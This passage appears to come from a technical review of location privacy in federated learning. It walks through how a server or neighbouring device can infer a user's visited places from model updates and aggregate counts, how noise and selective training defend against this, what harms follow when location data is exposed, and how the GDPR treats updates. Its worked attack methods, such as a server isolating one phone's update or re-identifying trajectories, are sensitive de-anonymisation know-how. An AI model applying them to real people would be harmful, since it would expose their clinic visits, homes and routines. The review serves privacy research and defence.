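Drawing new decoys every round does not solve this, because the server only has to keep the rows that arrive every time.

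Training on a single day's visits makes this a little harder, because the real places then also appear in some updates and not others. But over seven weeks of daily updates, Ines's weekly visit to the clinic appears seven times. If the phone draws 80 decoys a day from 2,980 unvisited places, each place has a 2.7% chance of being drawn each day. Most of them would appear once or twice over the seven weeks, and only about one would appear seven times or more.

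The phone could keep the same decoys permanently. Comparing rounds would then reveal nothing to the server until Ines went somewhere new. If the clinic's row were the only new one, it would have to be real, so the phone would need to add new decoys with every new place and keep those too. The decoys would also have to be near the places she really visits, or a server with a map could discount them.

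Phones can also hide their updates by mixing them with one another's. *Federated Hash Projected Latent Factor Learning* (He, 2026) describes a scheme in which each phone splits its update into random fragments that add up to the original. The phone keeps one fragment, sends the others to randomly chosen phones, and uploads its own fragment together with those it has received. In a simplified example, Ines's phone could split its update of 7 into 40 for Omar's phone, −21 for Lena's and −12 for itself. The total across all phones stays the same.

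He tested this on ratings from Amazon and Epinions, a product review site. Splitting raised the average error in an attacker's reconstructed ratings from 1.495 to 1.502 on Amazon and from 1.538 to 1.540 on Epinions, both increases of less than 0.5%. However, the test measured only how accurately the attacker recovered the ratings, while splitting is mainly meant to hide which items a user rated.

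### When a sum exposes one person

How well a sum of updates protects Ines depends on who else contributes to it. In a group of two, like those in the main experiment on SK Telecom's data, each participant can still work out the other's update.

Larger groups can still expose rarely visited places. Suppose 100 phones take part, each has been to 20 of the city's 3,000 places, and the visits are spread evenly. About 1,000 places would then have exactly one visitor in the group, and the sum for each of those places' rows would be one person's gradient. With 1,000 phones, only about 25 places would have a single visitor. Real visits cluster at popular places, which leaves more of the other places with only one visitor.

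The sum does not show whose gradient a row contains, but in matrix factorisation the server may be able to work it out. After one plain training step, every row that only Ines changed is a multiple of her private list p, so those rows all lie along one line, and the rows that only Omar changed lie along another. The server could sort the rows by direction into a separate list of places for each person. If one list included place 212 and nobody else in the group lived there, the server would know that the list was Ines's. Decoys would hide more here than in a single update, because they would leave fewer rows with only one contributor.

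The server could also subtract one sum from another. If the numbers from Ines, Omar and Lena total 22, and those from Omar and Lena alone total 15, then Ines's number is 7. In normal training this subtraction is inexact because the model changes between rounds, and everyone's gradients change with it. A server that departs from the protocol could send the same model twice, once with Ines in the group and once without.

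The server could also fill the group with simulated phones and subtract their updates, which it already knows, from the total. Or it could send Ines the ordinary model and everyone else an altered one that produces gradients of zero, so that the sum would be her update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues rule out such attacks by assuming that the server cannot tamper with the program and that most phones in each group are honest. They argue that it would be hard to assemble enough compromised phones in one city. That is reasonable for outsiders, but an operator who decides which phones to admit could invent them unless someone else checks that the phones are real.

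### Recovering trajectories from counts

The best evidence on what location sums reveal comes from counts of how many people were in each place at each time. Mobile operators have published or sold these counts, believing they protect individuals' privacy. In *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tried to reconstruct individual trajectories from such counts without any other information about the people.

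They used two datasets from a large Chinese city with more than 8,000 mobile masts. One held a week of network records from 100,000 people, and the other held two weeks of records from 15,500 users of an app. The researchers counted the people at each mast every half hour, then ran an attack with three stages:

1. **Night.** Most people stay where they are, so the attack links each person to the nearest available position in the next count.
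2. **Day.** People tend to keep moving in the same direction, so the attack predicts the next position as the current one plus the last movement. It then links everyone to the new positions in the way that makes the total error smallest.
3. **From one day to the next.** People return to the same places, so the attack joins each day's trajectory to the one on the following day that spent its time at the most similar set of masts.

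Suppose that between 8:00 and 8:30 one commuter travels from kilometre 0 to kilometre 3 of a road, while another travels from kilometre 8 to kilometre 5. The next count shows one person at 2 and one at 6. Linking each commuter to the nearest position would wrongly imply that both turned back. The daytime rule predicts 6 for the first commuter and 2 for the second, which correctly implies that they passed each other.

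The attack put people at the right mast at the right time for 91% of points in the app data and 73% in the network data. The recovered trajectories have no names, but more than 95% had a unique pair of most visited places. Someone who knew where Ines lived and worked could probably pick out hers. Replacing masts with whole districts raised the accuracy on the network data to 89%, because movements between large areas are easier to predict. It also reduced the share of unique trajectories to 62%.

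These figures are probably too high for most real data. In a separate test of group size, the paper reports an accuracy of only about 50% for 100,000 people, which does not fit its 73% for the full network dataset. The network data also averaged 261 records per person for 336 half-hour slots, so at least a fifth of the slots were empty. The researchers filled these with points on a straight line between known positions, which may have helped the attack because the daytime rule predicts that kind of movement.

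D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rebuilt the attack because the original data and code were not public. Zhen Tu, one of the original researchers, released code for a related paper in 2018, but without processed public data to run it on. On groups of 37 to 43 GeoLife users, the original method reached at most 41%. An improved version, which stores common movements and compares each day with several earlier ones, reached 54%. On 197 Porto taxis, the best result was 32%. D'Silva and colleagues call the original figures over-exaggerated.

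Their own test is also an imperfect comparison, because they shifted GeoLife recordings from different years onto the same dates to get enough people moving at once, and because taxis do not follow the routines that the attack relies on. But Xu and colleagues had reported 99% accuracy for groups of 1,000, so groups of about 40 should have been easy. The gap suggests that the attack depends heavily on regular, complete data.

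The attack also requires counts of the same people at every step. Training rounds usually involve different phones and produce gradients instead of counts, so the attack does not carry over directly. A federated service that counted the same phones every half hour would provide the counts the attack requires.

### Detecting one person in a count

In *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017) asked whether counts can reveal that a particular person is among those counted. This matters when being in the group is itself sensitive, as with a map of the movements of people with Alzheimer's disease.

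The experiment used hourly counts at London stations from the 10,000 most active travel cards in March 2010, with 150 cardholders as targets. The attacker collects counts for many groups, half of which include the target, and trains a classifier to detect whether a group includes the target. The table gives approximate scores on the scale used for the trajectory generators, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores assume that the attacker picks the best of four classifiers for each target, which is somewhat generous to the attacker.

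| What the attacker knows | Groups of 100 | Groups of 1,000 | Groups of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements of 1,100 travellers that week, including the target | 0.84 | 0.63 | Not tested |
| Earlier counts for the same groups, and whether the target was in them | Over 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Earlier counts for different groups, and whether the target was in them | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Large groups protected people well unless the attacker had earlier counts for the same people. Commuters were easier to detect because their movements were routine. With groups of 1,000 and earlier counts for the same groups, one classifier scored 0.97 on a Monday and 0.80 on a Saturday. San Francisco taxis, whose routes depend on their passengers, were much harder to detect.

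Guan, Guépin and colleagues (2024), in *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, object that only whoever produced the earlier counts would plausibly know who was in them. A federated server is in that position because it chooses the phones for each round. It knows when Ines took part and can use this to find out where she goes.

Suppose each phone reports a 1 for every place its owner has visited, and 1% of users have been to the clinic. In rounds of 100 phones, the clinic's total averages about 1, with a standard deviation of about 1. If the server averages 50 rounds with Ines and 50 without her, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.2, so the extra 1 from her phone is easy to detect. With 1,000 phones per round, the server would need about 500 rounds of each type for the same precision. A service with millions of users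 might never choose her phone that often, and gradients would give a less steady signal than ones and zeros.

### Location heatmaps from masked and noisy reports

Bagdasaryan and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed a system for mapping where people are without showing the server anyone's location. Each phone sends a list with a 1 for the map square it is in and a 0 for every other square, and secure aggregation adds up the lists. These counts have no rigorous privacy guarantee, so the phones also add random noise to provide differential privacy.

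Each phone adds only a tiny share of the noise. With a group of 10,000 phones and the privacy parameter epsilon set to 1 (smaller values are stricter), the combined noise in each square has a standard deviation of about 1.4. On average, about one phone in the group adds any noise to a given square. Ines's report therefore contains almost no noise, and only the masks protect her until the server has the total.

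Noise of 1.4 is small compared with the count in a busy square but too large for a nearly empty one. The system therefore starts with large squares and splits only those with enough people in them. It reserves most of its privacy budget, the total epsilon it may use, for the final map. The researchers simulated 10,000 people in Manhattan, using the brightness of a published population map as a measure of population density.

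| Method | Mean squared error (× 10⁻¹³) | Numbers sent per phone |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 7.75 | 2 |
| One fine grid | 41.40 | 1,048,576 |
| Ten grids of different sizes at once | 8.81 | 1,398,100 |
| Squares split step by step | 7.88 | 340 |

In the Manhattan simulation, splitting squares step by step added less than 2% to the error from sampling so few people. Pyrgelis and colleagues got much worse results when they added noise to their London counts. At the same epsilon, the simplest method that protected a traveller's whole week left the counts wrong by roughly 82 times their true size on average. The noise had to cover every entry a traveller could contribute to in a week, which was as many as 207, whereas each person in the Manhattan simulation contributed one location to one map.

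Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested the system on real check-ins from 2,293 people in Tokyo, each of whom had been to many places. Even with the best settings, the error was more than six times as large as without privacy protection.

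## Protecting locations with noise and selective training

Unlike secure aggregation, differential privacy limits what the finished model retains about each person. It adds random noise and calculates how much any one record could still change the result.

Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as training a model with noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

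Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose D contains Ines's visit to the clinic and D′ does not. If δ is zero, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with the visit as without it. An attacker who studies the model can therefore raise their estimate of the odds that she went by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever attack they use. The table applies this limit to an attacker who initially sees a 1% chance that she went.

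| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds | Highest probability the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.6% |

Real attacks may fall far short of the limits that differential privacy guarantees. Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?*, describe an epsilon of up to 1 as strong and up to 10 as realistic. They add that deep learning researchers often use higher values, because the noise may stop attacks in practice even when the guarantee is weak.

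The other parameter, δ, allows for a small chance that the limit fails. A program that published each record in full with probability 0.001 would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.001. Given 17,700 trajectories, it would expose about 18. Buchholz and colleagues therefore recommend a δ well below one divided by the number of records.

### One night or a hundred

The "one record" in the definition can be a visit, a trajectory or everything a user has contributed. Suppose the training data contains a hundred of Ines's nights at home, and the system protects each visit with an epsilon of 0.1. Removing one night changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. For all hundred nights, the epsilons can add up to 10, which raises that limit to about 22,000. The guarantee hides whether she was at home on a particular night but hardly limits what the model can reveal about where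 she lives.

Seven visits to the clinic would add up to an epsilon of only 0.7, a factor of about two. Protection per visit is therefore weakest for the places people go most often, usually their home and workplace. Protection per user compares the dataset with one without any of Ines's data, so a single epsilon covers all her nights and appointments. It requires more noise, because a whole history can change the model more than one visit can.

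Buchholz and colleagues protect each trajectory separately, with an epsilon of 10. Their version of GeoLife has 69,504 trajectories from 182 people, or about 382 each. Adding up the epsilons for an average person gives more than 3,800, which is too high to guarantee meaningful privacy in practice. This protection suits their Porto taxi data better, because a passenger who took one taxi gets the full guarantee, although the driver, with thousands of trips, does not.

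### Where the noise goes

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which changes each training step as follows:

1. Calculate a separate gradient g for each record.
2. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a limit C, by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the total.
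4. Keep a running account of the epsilon used so far.

Clipping is necessary because the noise can only hide a contribution of limited size. Suppose Ines's visit produces a gradient of (−0.42, 0.14), with a length of 0.44, for the clinic's row. With a limit of 0.1, clipping shrinks it to about (−0.095, 0.032). If σ is 1, the noise in each number is typically about 0.1, enough to hide her visit. But if a thousand records push the row in the same direction, their clipped gradients can add up to a length of 100. The noise barely affects that total, so the model can still learn what many people have in common.

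To protect a whole user, the system clips and adds noise to each phone's entire update. If the server adds the noise, the finished model gets the protection, but the server has already seen the clean updates. With local differential privacy, each phone adds the noise before sending anything. Zheng and colleagues define it by requiring that any two inputs, x and x′, produce every output y with similar probabilities:

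Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = y]

Local noise reduces accuracy more than noise added by the server because each phone has to add enough to hide its own data. If 1,000 phones do this, their average is about 32 times as noisy as it would be if the server added the same amount once. Phones that use secure aggregation can avoid most of this extra accuracy loss by each adding a small share of the noise, as in the location heatmaps that Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed.

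Geo-indistinguishability adds noise to the location itself before training. It makes nearby places hard to tell apart, but allows distant ones to remain distinguishable:

Pr[M(l) = z] ≤ e^(ε·d(l, l′)) · Pr[M(l′) = z]

Here l and l′ are two possible true locations, z is the reported one, and d is the distance between l and l′. With an epsilon of 0.01 per metre, the standard mechanism moves a point by 200 metres on average. Any given report is at most 1.6 times as likely if Ines is at her clinic as if she is at a pharmacy 50 metres away. When the clinic is compared with her office, a kilometre away, the limit is about 22,000 times. If her phone draws new noise every night, the average of a hundred reports from home would typically be only about 25 metres off. The phone can prevent this by drawing the noise once per place and reusing it.

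### What noise costs a location model

Cai and colleagues trained their best place recommender, GETNext, with DP-SGD on the Foursquare data. At an epsilon of 5, its top-10 accuracy fell from 71% to 4.97%. Even this accuracy came with a weak guarantee. They set δ to 0.001, which is about 18 times one divided by the number of trajectories. The formula they give for the noise is

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) ÷ ε

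This covers a single release, and Buchholz and colleagues note that it holds only for an epsilon below 1. Training involves thousands of releases, so the total epsilon was higher than 5 unless Cai and colleagues also accounted for the repetition.

Bakopoulou and colleagues added noise to the updates of their signal-strength model. At an epsilon of 10, the attack performed poorly, but the model's prediction error rose from about 5 decibels to about 25. This means the predicted signal power went from being off by a factor of about three to being off by a factor of more than 300.

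The model's size helps explain this. Each of its roughly 145,000 weights and biases gets its own noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.48 under the researchers' settings. Together, these noise values form a vector about 185 times as long as the longest gradient that clipping allows. Averaging over thousands of phones would cancel much of the noise, but the campus data came from only seven devices.

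More training does not remove the problem. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* explains that the true gradients shrink as the model approaches its best state, but the noise stays the same size. With a fixed learning rate, the model keeps moving around the best state without settling there.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much protection the noise gives by running their attack, ST-GIA, against models trained with DP-SGD, with geo-indistinguishability, and with their own adaptive method. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 65% of the time in their overall comparison on the New York bus data. The table shows the success rates with each defence.

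| Epsilon | New York, DP-SGD | New York, geo-ind. | New York, adaptive | Gowalla, DP-SGD | Gowalla, geo-ind. | Gowalla, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 8% | 9% | 4% | 9% | 2% |
| 5 | 14% | 17% | 15% | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| 10 | 23% | 26% | 23% | 19% | 22% | 17% |
| 20 | 40% | 38% | 34% | 21% | 34% | 24% |
| 50 | 51% | 54% | 48% | 37% | 41% | 35% |

Noise with an epsilon of 10 stopped most of the attacks, although in theory it still allows an attacker to become almost certain about a visit. This supports the view that noise can help in practice even when its theoretical guarantee is weak, at least against this attack, which ran for at most 200 steps.

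The columns are hard to compare because the same epsilon means different things in different methods. In DP-SGD it limits the effect of a record on the gradient, while in geo-indistinguishability it has to be multiplied by a distance. Comparing accuracy at the same attack success rate is fairer, and Zheng and colleagues also did this. In that comparison, the adaptive method was the most accurate and DP-SGD was usually the least.

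### Why place recommendation suffers

A recommender chooses among thousands of places, most with few visitors. The Foursquare data that Cai and colleagues used averages 14 check-ins per place. Suppose Ines's clinic appears in 14 of 14,000 training examples, and the phone or server trains on 32 examples at a time, so one pass through the data takes about 440 steps. DP-SGD adds noise to the clinic's row in every step, but the row gets useful information in at most 14 of them.

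Cai and colleagues also point out that the same sequence of places can lead to different next places for different people. To predict where Ines goes after work, the model has to learn from her own small history. Per-user protection is meant to prevent this, so a strictly protected shared model loses the accuracy gained from her individual patterns. A design like PMF could avoid part of this conflict by keeping the personal part of the model on her phone, where it needs no noise.

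Models that generate artificial trajectories do not need to predict any one person's next move, but they also lose detail. Buchholz and colleagues trained three kinds of generator with DP-SGD on 1,559,209 Porto taxi trips and on the much smaller GeoLife dataset. On the Porto data, DP-SGD roughly doubled the distance between the overall distributions of real and artificial points for a diffusion model and an autoencoder that also received details of real trips, such as their start and length. The artificial trips kept the general shape of the city but lost much of the road network. On GeoLife, most of the output was unusable.

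The diffusion model DiffTraj performed best on the Porto data without protection, but a generative adversarial network overtook it once DP-SGD added noise to training. The researchers suggest this may be because only the network's generator needed noise, and it has about half as many parameters as the other models. DP-SGD also slowed training, increasing the diffusion model's time from about six hours to 54.

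This study measured the usefulness of the artificial data in eleven ways, but not how much an attacker could still learn from it. The four other studies of location models discussed here tested their defences against attacks.

### Does local noise fail?

Long and colleagues tested noise in DCLR and MAC, the two systems without an averaging server. They concluded that noise stops their attack only when there is so much that the recommender becomes impractical. Their results are less clear-cut. The table gives the attack's F1 score, followed by the recommender's top-10 hit ratio.

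| System and dataset | No noise | Noise of 0.01 | Noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLR, Foursquare | 0.61 / 0.430 | 0.28 / 0.291 | 0.20 / 0.242 |
| DCLR, Weeplaces | 0.64 / 0.466 | 0.47 / 0.424 | 0.38 / 0.356 |
| MAC, Foursquare | 0.53 / 0.432 | 0.30 / 0.419 | 0.19 / 0.316 |
| MAC, Weeplaces | 0.54 / 0.484 | 0.32 / 0.434 | 0.28 / 0.393 |

In MAC on the Foursquare data, noise of 0.01 cut the F1 score by 44% and the hit ratio by only 3%, which few operators would call impractical. The conclusion that noise is impractical fits DCLR much better, since its hit ratio on the same data fell by almost a third. The difference may arise because DCLR devices combine noisy models, while MAC devices learn only from one another's noisy predictions.

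The remaining leak is serious, since an F1 score of 0.30 is far above the 0.04 from random guessing. Long and colleagues call the defence local differential privacy, but they add noise directly to the model's weights and don't describe any clipping. Without a limit on how far one visit can move the weights, a noise level of 0.01 does not correspond to any epsilon.

The hit ratios also look better than the accuracy in Cai and colleagues' experiment partly because the task was easier. Each model ranked the true next place against the 200 nearest unvisited ones, so a random ranking would put it in the top ten about 5% of the time. Cai and colleagues' model chose from 4,556 places, so a random ranking would put the true one in the top ten about 0.2% of the time.

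### Hiding chosen places

A person may not mind others knowing their favourite café, so it can make sense to protect only the visits they want to hide. The simplest way is to reset the clinic's row to its starting values before Ines's phone shares its model. But the rows for the pharmacy next door and the nearest station also changed, and they can still reveal the visit.

Long and colleagues' defence, AGD, trains the model to hide these traces as well. The phone runs a copy of their attack against its own model during training. It penalises the model whenever the attack rates a sensitive place differently from five randomly chosen unrelated ones:

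total loss = prediction loss + μ · (average difference in the attack's ratings)

If the attack gives the clinic a probability of 0.8 and the unrelated places an average of 0.2, the difference is 0.6. The researchers set μ to 0.6, so this difference adds 0.36 to the loss. The attack keeps learning as the model trains, so the model has to hide the clinic from an improving attack. The table compares this method with resetting rows in MAC on the Foursquare data. The F1 scores cover only the hidden places, and the hit ratio is listed after each score.

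| Places to hide | Resetting rows | AGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 / 0.422 | 0.14 / 0.431 |
| 10 | 0.28 / 0.348 | 0.15 / 0.419 |
| 20 | 0.16 / 0.271 | 0.16 / 0.353 |

AGD can hide up to ten places with little loss in hit ratio, but hiding 20 lowers it by almost a fifth. Long and colleagues tested AGD only against their own attack, the same one the model is trained to resist. An attacker who used a different method might still find a hidden place, such as a clinic, and AGD sets no limit on how much that attacker could learn.

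Selective differential privacy offers a formal limit, but only for the information a person or operator has marked as sensitive. Cai and colleagues tested a version called JFT, which first trains normally on data with the sensitive information removed, then trains on the complete data with DP-SGD. This order lets the model learn most of what it needs before DP-SGD adds noise.

How well this worked depended on what it had to hide:

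- **Most visited places.** JFT cut the success of the extraction attack from 30% to 1%, for a 10% loss in accuracy. Geo-indistinguishability did about as well. It was also better at suggesting somewhere within 400 metres of the hidden place, so its recommendations could still be useful.
- **Sequences of visits.** Every defence prevented extraction, including simpler ones such as stopping training early.
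- **Single visits.** No defence hid whether a particular visit was in the training data without a large loss of accuracy. Protecting just 30% of the visits cost 20%.
- **Whole trajectories.** JFT could hide a chosen 30% cheaply, but hiding all of them cost much more.

Hiding a single visit distorts the training data because removing it changes the sequence around it. If the first phase removes Ines's visit to the clinic, the model learns a direct trip from her office to her home. If the phase removes enough visits, the model learns many trips that nobody made.

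The researchers also chose the protected 30% at random. In practice, people would have to mark their own sensitive places, and they might mark a clinic but forget the pharmacy where they collect the prescription. The formal guarantee does not cover a visit that someone can infer from unmarked ones.

### Changing the noise from round to round

Gradients reveal more in early rounds than in late ones, so Zheng and colleagues' adaptive method varies the noise. It estimates the risk γ of each round from how often an attack succeeds and how many steps it needs. The round then gets this share of the epsilon that is left:

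share = e^(−γ)

A riskier round gets a smaller share of the privacy budget, and so more noise. If the total epsilon were 10 and round 1 had a risk of 2, that round would get 1.35, leaving 8.65 for the remaining rounds.

However, the rule can give the first round less noise than an equal split would. An equal split of the privacy budget over 50 rounds gives each round 0.2. In the method, γ is a weighted average of two risk measures, and Zheng and colleagues do not say how they scale them. If both stay between 0 and 1, γ cannot exceed 1, and round 1 gets at least 37% of the total budget, or 3.7. Round 1, the most exposed round, would then have the weakest protection. It would get more noise than under an equal split only if γ were above about 3.9.

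The method adds noise to the locations themselves. Each user defines an area in which they might plausibly be, and the phone replaces the true location with another from that area, usually one nearby. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses the campus. The replacement locations are realistic, which helps the model, but they all reveal that the student is on campus. On the New York data, the whole method was no better than plain DP-SGD at stopping the attack until epsilon reached 20.

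*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* instead proposes NODE, a method that adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so the update still points partly in the direction that improves the model. The paper reports that NODE balanced accuracy and protection better than existing defences in tests with five inversion attacks on photographs and chest X-rays.

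This could be risky for models that use place numbers, because the server can list the possible answers. If g is the true gradient and g′ is the one the phone sends, noise at right angles means that

g′ · g = g · g

Suppose one visit to the clinic produces the gradient (2, 0), and the phone adds the perpendicular noise (0, 5) and sends (2, 5). The server can calculate the gradient for every place in the city and check whether its dot product with (2, 5) equals its dot product with itself. For the clinic, both are 4. If a visit to the office would have produced (1, 1), the two values are 7 and 2, so the server can rule out the office. A batch of many visits has far too many combinations to check this way, and nobody can list every possible X-ray. Ordinary DP-SGD noise goes in all directions, so no such equation holds.

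### Choosing what to train on

Bakopoulou and colleagues' attack recovers roughly the average location of a batch. Their two defences let the phone choose training points that make this average misleading, without adding noise.

The first rule, Diverse Batch, groups nearby measurements into clusters and trains on the central point of each. Given three measurements at Ines's home and one at the clinic, it keeps one point from each place, which moves the average from 1 km to 2 km east of her home. On the campus data, it kept about 16 of the 3,492 measurements in a typical week. With several local training steps, the earth mover's distance rose from 9.7 to 15.2, compared with 21.3 for random guesses, and prediction error hardly changed. But with a single step, prediction error rose from 4.93 to 8.78 decibels.

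Picking the same number of points at random left the attack about as effective as before, because most of the points still came from the same few places. Using fewer points therefore doesn't explain the improvement with Diverse Batch. That improvement is also less certain than it looks, because 64% of the attempts against Diverse Batch failed, so the distance is based on only about four recovered locations.

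A server that knows the rule may be able to undo it. On Monday, Ines's phone would train on one point at home and one at the office, with an average 2 km east of her home. On Tuesday, it would add the clinic, and the average would move to 2.67 km east and 0.33 km north. In plain federated learning, the server also knows how many points each update used. If all the points have equal weight, it can multiply each average by its number of points and subtract:

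3 × (2.67, 0.33) − 2 × (2, 0) ≈ (4, 1)

That is the clinic. Uneven weights would make the answer less exact, but the rule itself does nothing to prevent the calculation.

The second rule, Farthest Batch, finds the cluster farthest from the day's true average and takes its training points from there first. In the daily tests with several local steps, the earth mover's distance was 22.9, up from 20.1 under Diverse Batch, which is worse for the attacker than guessing at random. But the points it trains on are real and may come from the place a person most wants to hide.

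If Ines's phone records her location at a steady rate on a Tuesday, the day's average location is 1.7 km from her home, 2.3 km from her office and 2.5 km from the clinic. Farthest Batch therefore selects points from the clinic. If all the selected points come from there, their average is the clinic's location, and the server can recover it exactly by dividing the gradients. Several steps of plain gradient descent don't prevent this, because every step uses the same coordinates.

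By earth mover's distance, this would be an improvement. An attack that recovers the day's true average scores about 2.0 km for Ines, while one that recovers only the clinic scores 2.7 km, because the clinic is far from where she spends most of her time. The phone therefore gets a better score for hiding her home and office, even if it does so by revealing her medical appointment. The researchers found that training on a single point gave the best privacy, but by this reasoning it gives the server one exact place.

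The same problem affects Bakopoulou and colleagues' comparison with differential privacy. They report that Farthest Batch predicts signal strength better than DP-SGD at the same level of privacy, but they measure privacy by the earth mover's distance and the distance from the day's average. Both measures can improve when the server learns about an unusual place. Differential privacy limits what the server can learn about a visit under any attack, and neither selection rule sets such a limit. Bakopoulou and colleagues suggest combining selection with differential privacy, which would add a formal limit but also make predictions less accurate because of the noise.

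## Harms from exposed locations and the legal status of updates

The best-documented harms from exposed locations happened outside federated learning. In these cases, apps, phone companies or data brokers (companies that buy and resell personal data) held the raw records.

In July 2021, the Catholic news site The Pillar reported that a senior priest at the US bishops' conference had regularly used the gay dating app Grindr. The Pillar had obtained commercially available app records that contained no names, but it could link one phone to the priest because the phone kept appearing at his home and office. He resigned.

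Other records have exposed people's religious practice and visits to clinics. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the broker Kochava in 2022. In a sample of Kochava's data, the FTC had found a phone that was taken to a women's reproductive health clinic and could trace it to a single-family home. In 2024 Senator Ron Wyden reported that an anti-abortion group had used another broker's data to send adverts to people who had visited any of about 600 Planned Parenthood clinics. The news site Motherboard reported in 2020 that the broker X-Mode was collecting locations from a Muslim prayer app and selling data to US military contractors.

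People with authorised access to location data can also misuse it. In 2022 US prosecutors charged a deputy marshal with using a police phone-location service to track people he knew personally. A stalker without such access may be able to buy the data. In 2019 a Motherboard reporter gave a bounty hunter $300 and a phone number, and received the phone's approximate location.

The fitness app Strava exposed soldiers' locations without publishing anyone's individual route. Its world map showed its users' combined exercise activity, and in January 2018 an Australian student noticed that jogging routes on the map outlined military bases in Syria and Afghanistan. Combining the data hid individuals in crowded cities, but soldiers were almost the only people using the app in the desert.

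Hackers can also steal the location data that brokers collect. In January 2025, hackers posted a sample of tens of millions of location points from Gravy Analytics. A month earlier, the FTC had accused the company of selling data on visits to medical and religious sites without proper consent.

Even accurate location records can point to the wrong person. A cyclist in Gainesville, Florida, became a burglary suspect because his exercise app had sent his location to Google as he rode past the burgled house three times in an hour. He had to hire a lawyer to clear himself.

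None of these cases involved updates from federated training. The evidence that updates can expose people comes from experiments, mostly with simulated phones. Outsiders would struggle to detect real misuse, because an operator can analyse stored updates without contacting the phones again.

### What each harm requires

A leak precise enough to cause one of these harms may be too imprecise to cause another. The table lists the information each harm requires and who could get it from federated training.

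| Harm | Information required | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing a military base or a shelter | Activity in an otherwise quiet area, with no names or times | Anyone who sees the summed updates, and possibly users of the finished model |
| Outing someone or exposing a clinic visit | One place and the person's identity | The server, a neighbouring device in DCLR or MAC, or someone who tests a suspicion on the finished model |
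| Turning up at someone's home | A building | The server, especially if the person's data comes mostly from home |
| Intercepting someone on a regular trip | A place, a day and an approximate hour | A server that receives frequent updates, or someone who extracts sequences from the model |
| Linking someone to a crime scene | A place within tens of metres and a time within minutes | Police who obtain frequent individual updates from the operator |

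The precision needed to identify a place also depends on its surroundings. A location estimate with an error of 500 metres leaves dozens of possible places in the middle of Ines's city, but it could identify a clinic alone on the edge of town.

A stalker who is Ines's former partner may already know where she lives and works and need only confirm one suspicion, but would normally have no access to her updates. An employee of the operator can read her updates but may know nothing else about her. An employee who is also her former partner is much more dangerous, as in the allegations against the deputy marshal.

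Wrong inferences can also cause harm. About 60% of the places that Long and colleagues inferred in their attack on neighbouring devices were correct. Such inferences would be poor evidence in court, but someone who wanted to harass Ines might not care, and an employer might deny her a promotion because of a wrong one and never tell her why.

### When an update counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, adopted a draft explaining how to apply this test. The draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others, with or without a name, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently.

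The same data can be personal for one company and anonymous for another, depending on whether each could reasonably link it to a person. An operator that receives Ines's update through her account knows whose it is, so if the changed rows show where she has been, the update is personal data for that operator. Hiring a cloud company to run the server doesn't change this, because a company that processes data for a client has to treat it as personal if the client does.

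Removing the account name may not be enough. The draft proposes three criteria for anonymous data:

- **No record isolation.** No unique combination of details belongs to one person.
- **No linkage.** Nobody can match the data to other records about the same person.
- **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to learn something about a specific person that they could not have learned from general knowledge.

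A plain update from a model with a place table would often fail all three criteria. Few people have visited exactly the same places as Ines, someone could match her list to another dataset, and the list reveals her clinic. Data that fails a criterion needs further analysis but is not automatically personal. One of the draft's examples, which is close to her case, describes 24-hour tracks without names in which one user spends every night in the same residential building and every working day in the same commercial building. The EDPB concludes that anyone could infer the user's home and work addresses.

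With secure aggregation, the operator cannot read the individual update, so the remaining question is whether the sum exposes anyone. The draft covers exposure by subtracting one total from another, with the example of two company reports that together reveal one engineer's salary. The same reasoning would apply to two sums of updates that differ only in whether they include Ines's.

The GDPR also covers the training on a user's phone, even if nothing that leaves the phone is personal data. The guidelines cite an EU court ruling that a company can be jointly responsible for data it cannot access if it helps decide why and how that data is processed. An operator therefore cannot avoid the law just by leaving the raw data on phones.

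Stricter rules may apply to data about clinic visits. The GDPR generally prohibits processing data about health or religion unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, the EDPB (2024) cites a court ruling that this ban can cover a whole dataset if sensitive and other data were collected together and could not be separated at the time of collection. An update that mixes information about Ines's visits to her clinic, office and gym might fall under the same rule, although the opinion does not discuss location models.

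In a joint report on federated learning, the EDPS and AEPD (2025), the data protection authorities for the EU's institutions and for Spain, warn operators not to assume that updates or finished models are anonymous. They recommend assessing each system separately. However, they say that reconstructing the training data from updates is complicated and in most cases may not be possible.

That reassurance is too general for location models. If the changed rows in a place table already list the places, an attacker doesn't need to reconstruct anything. Updates in the travel-time system GOF-TTE revealed many of the roads that two drivers had used, yet the report also gives vehicles as an example of sending model parameters without revealing personal data such as location.

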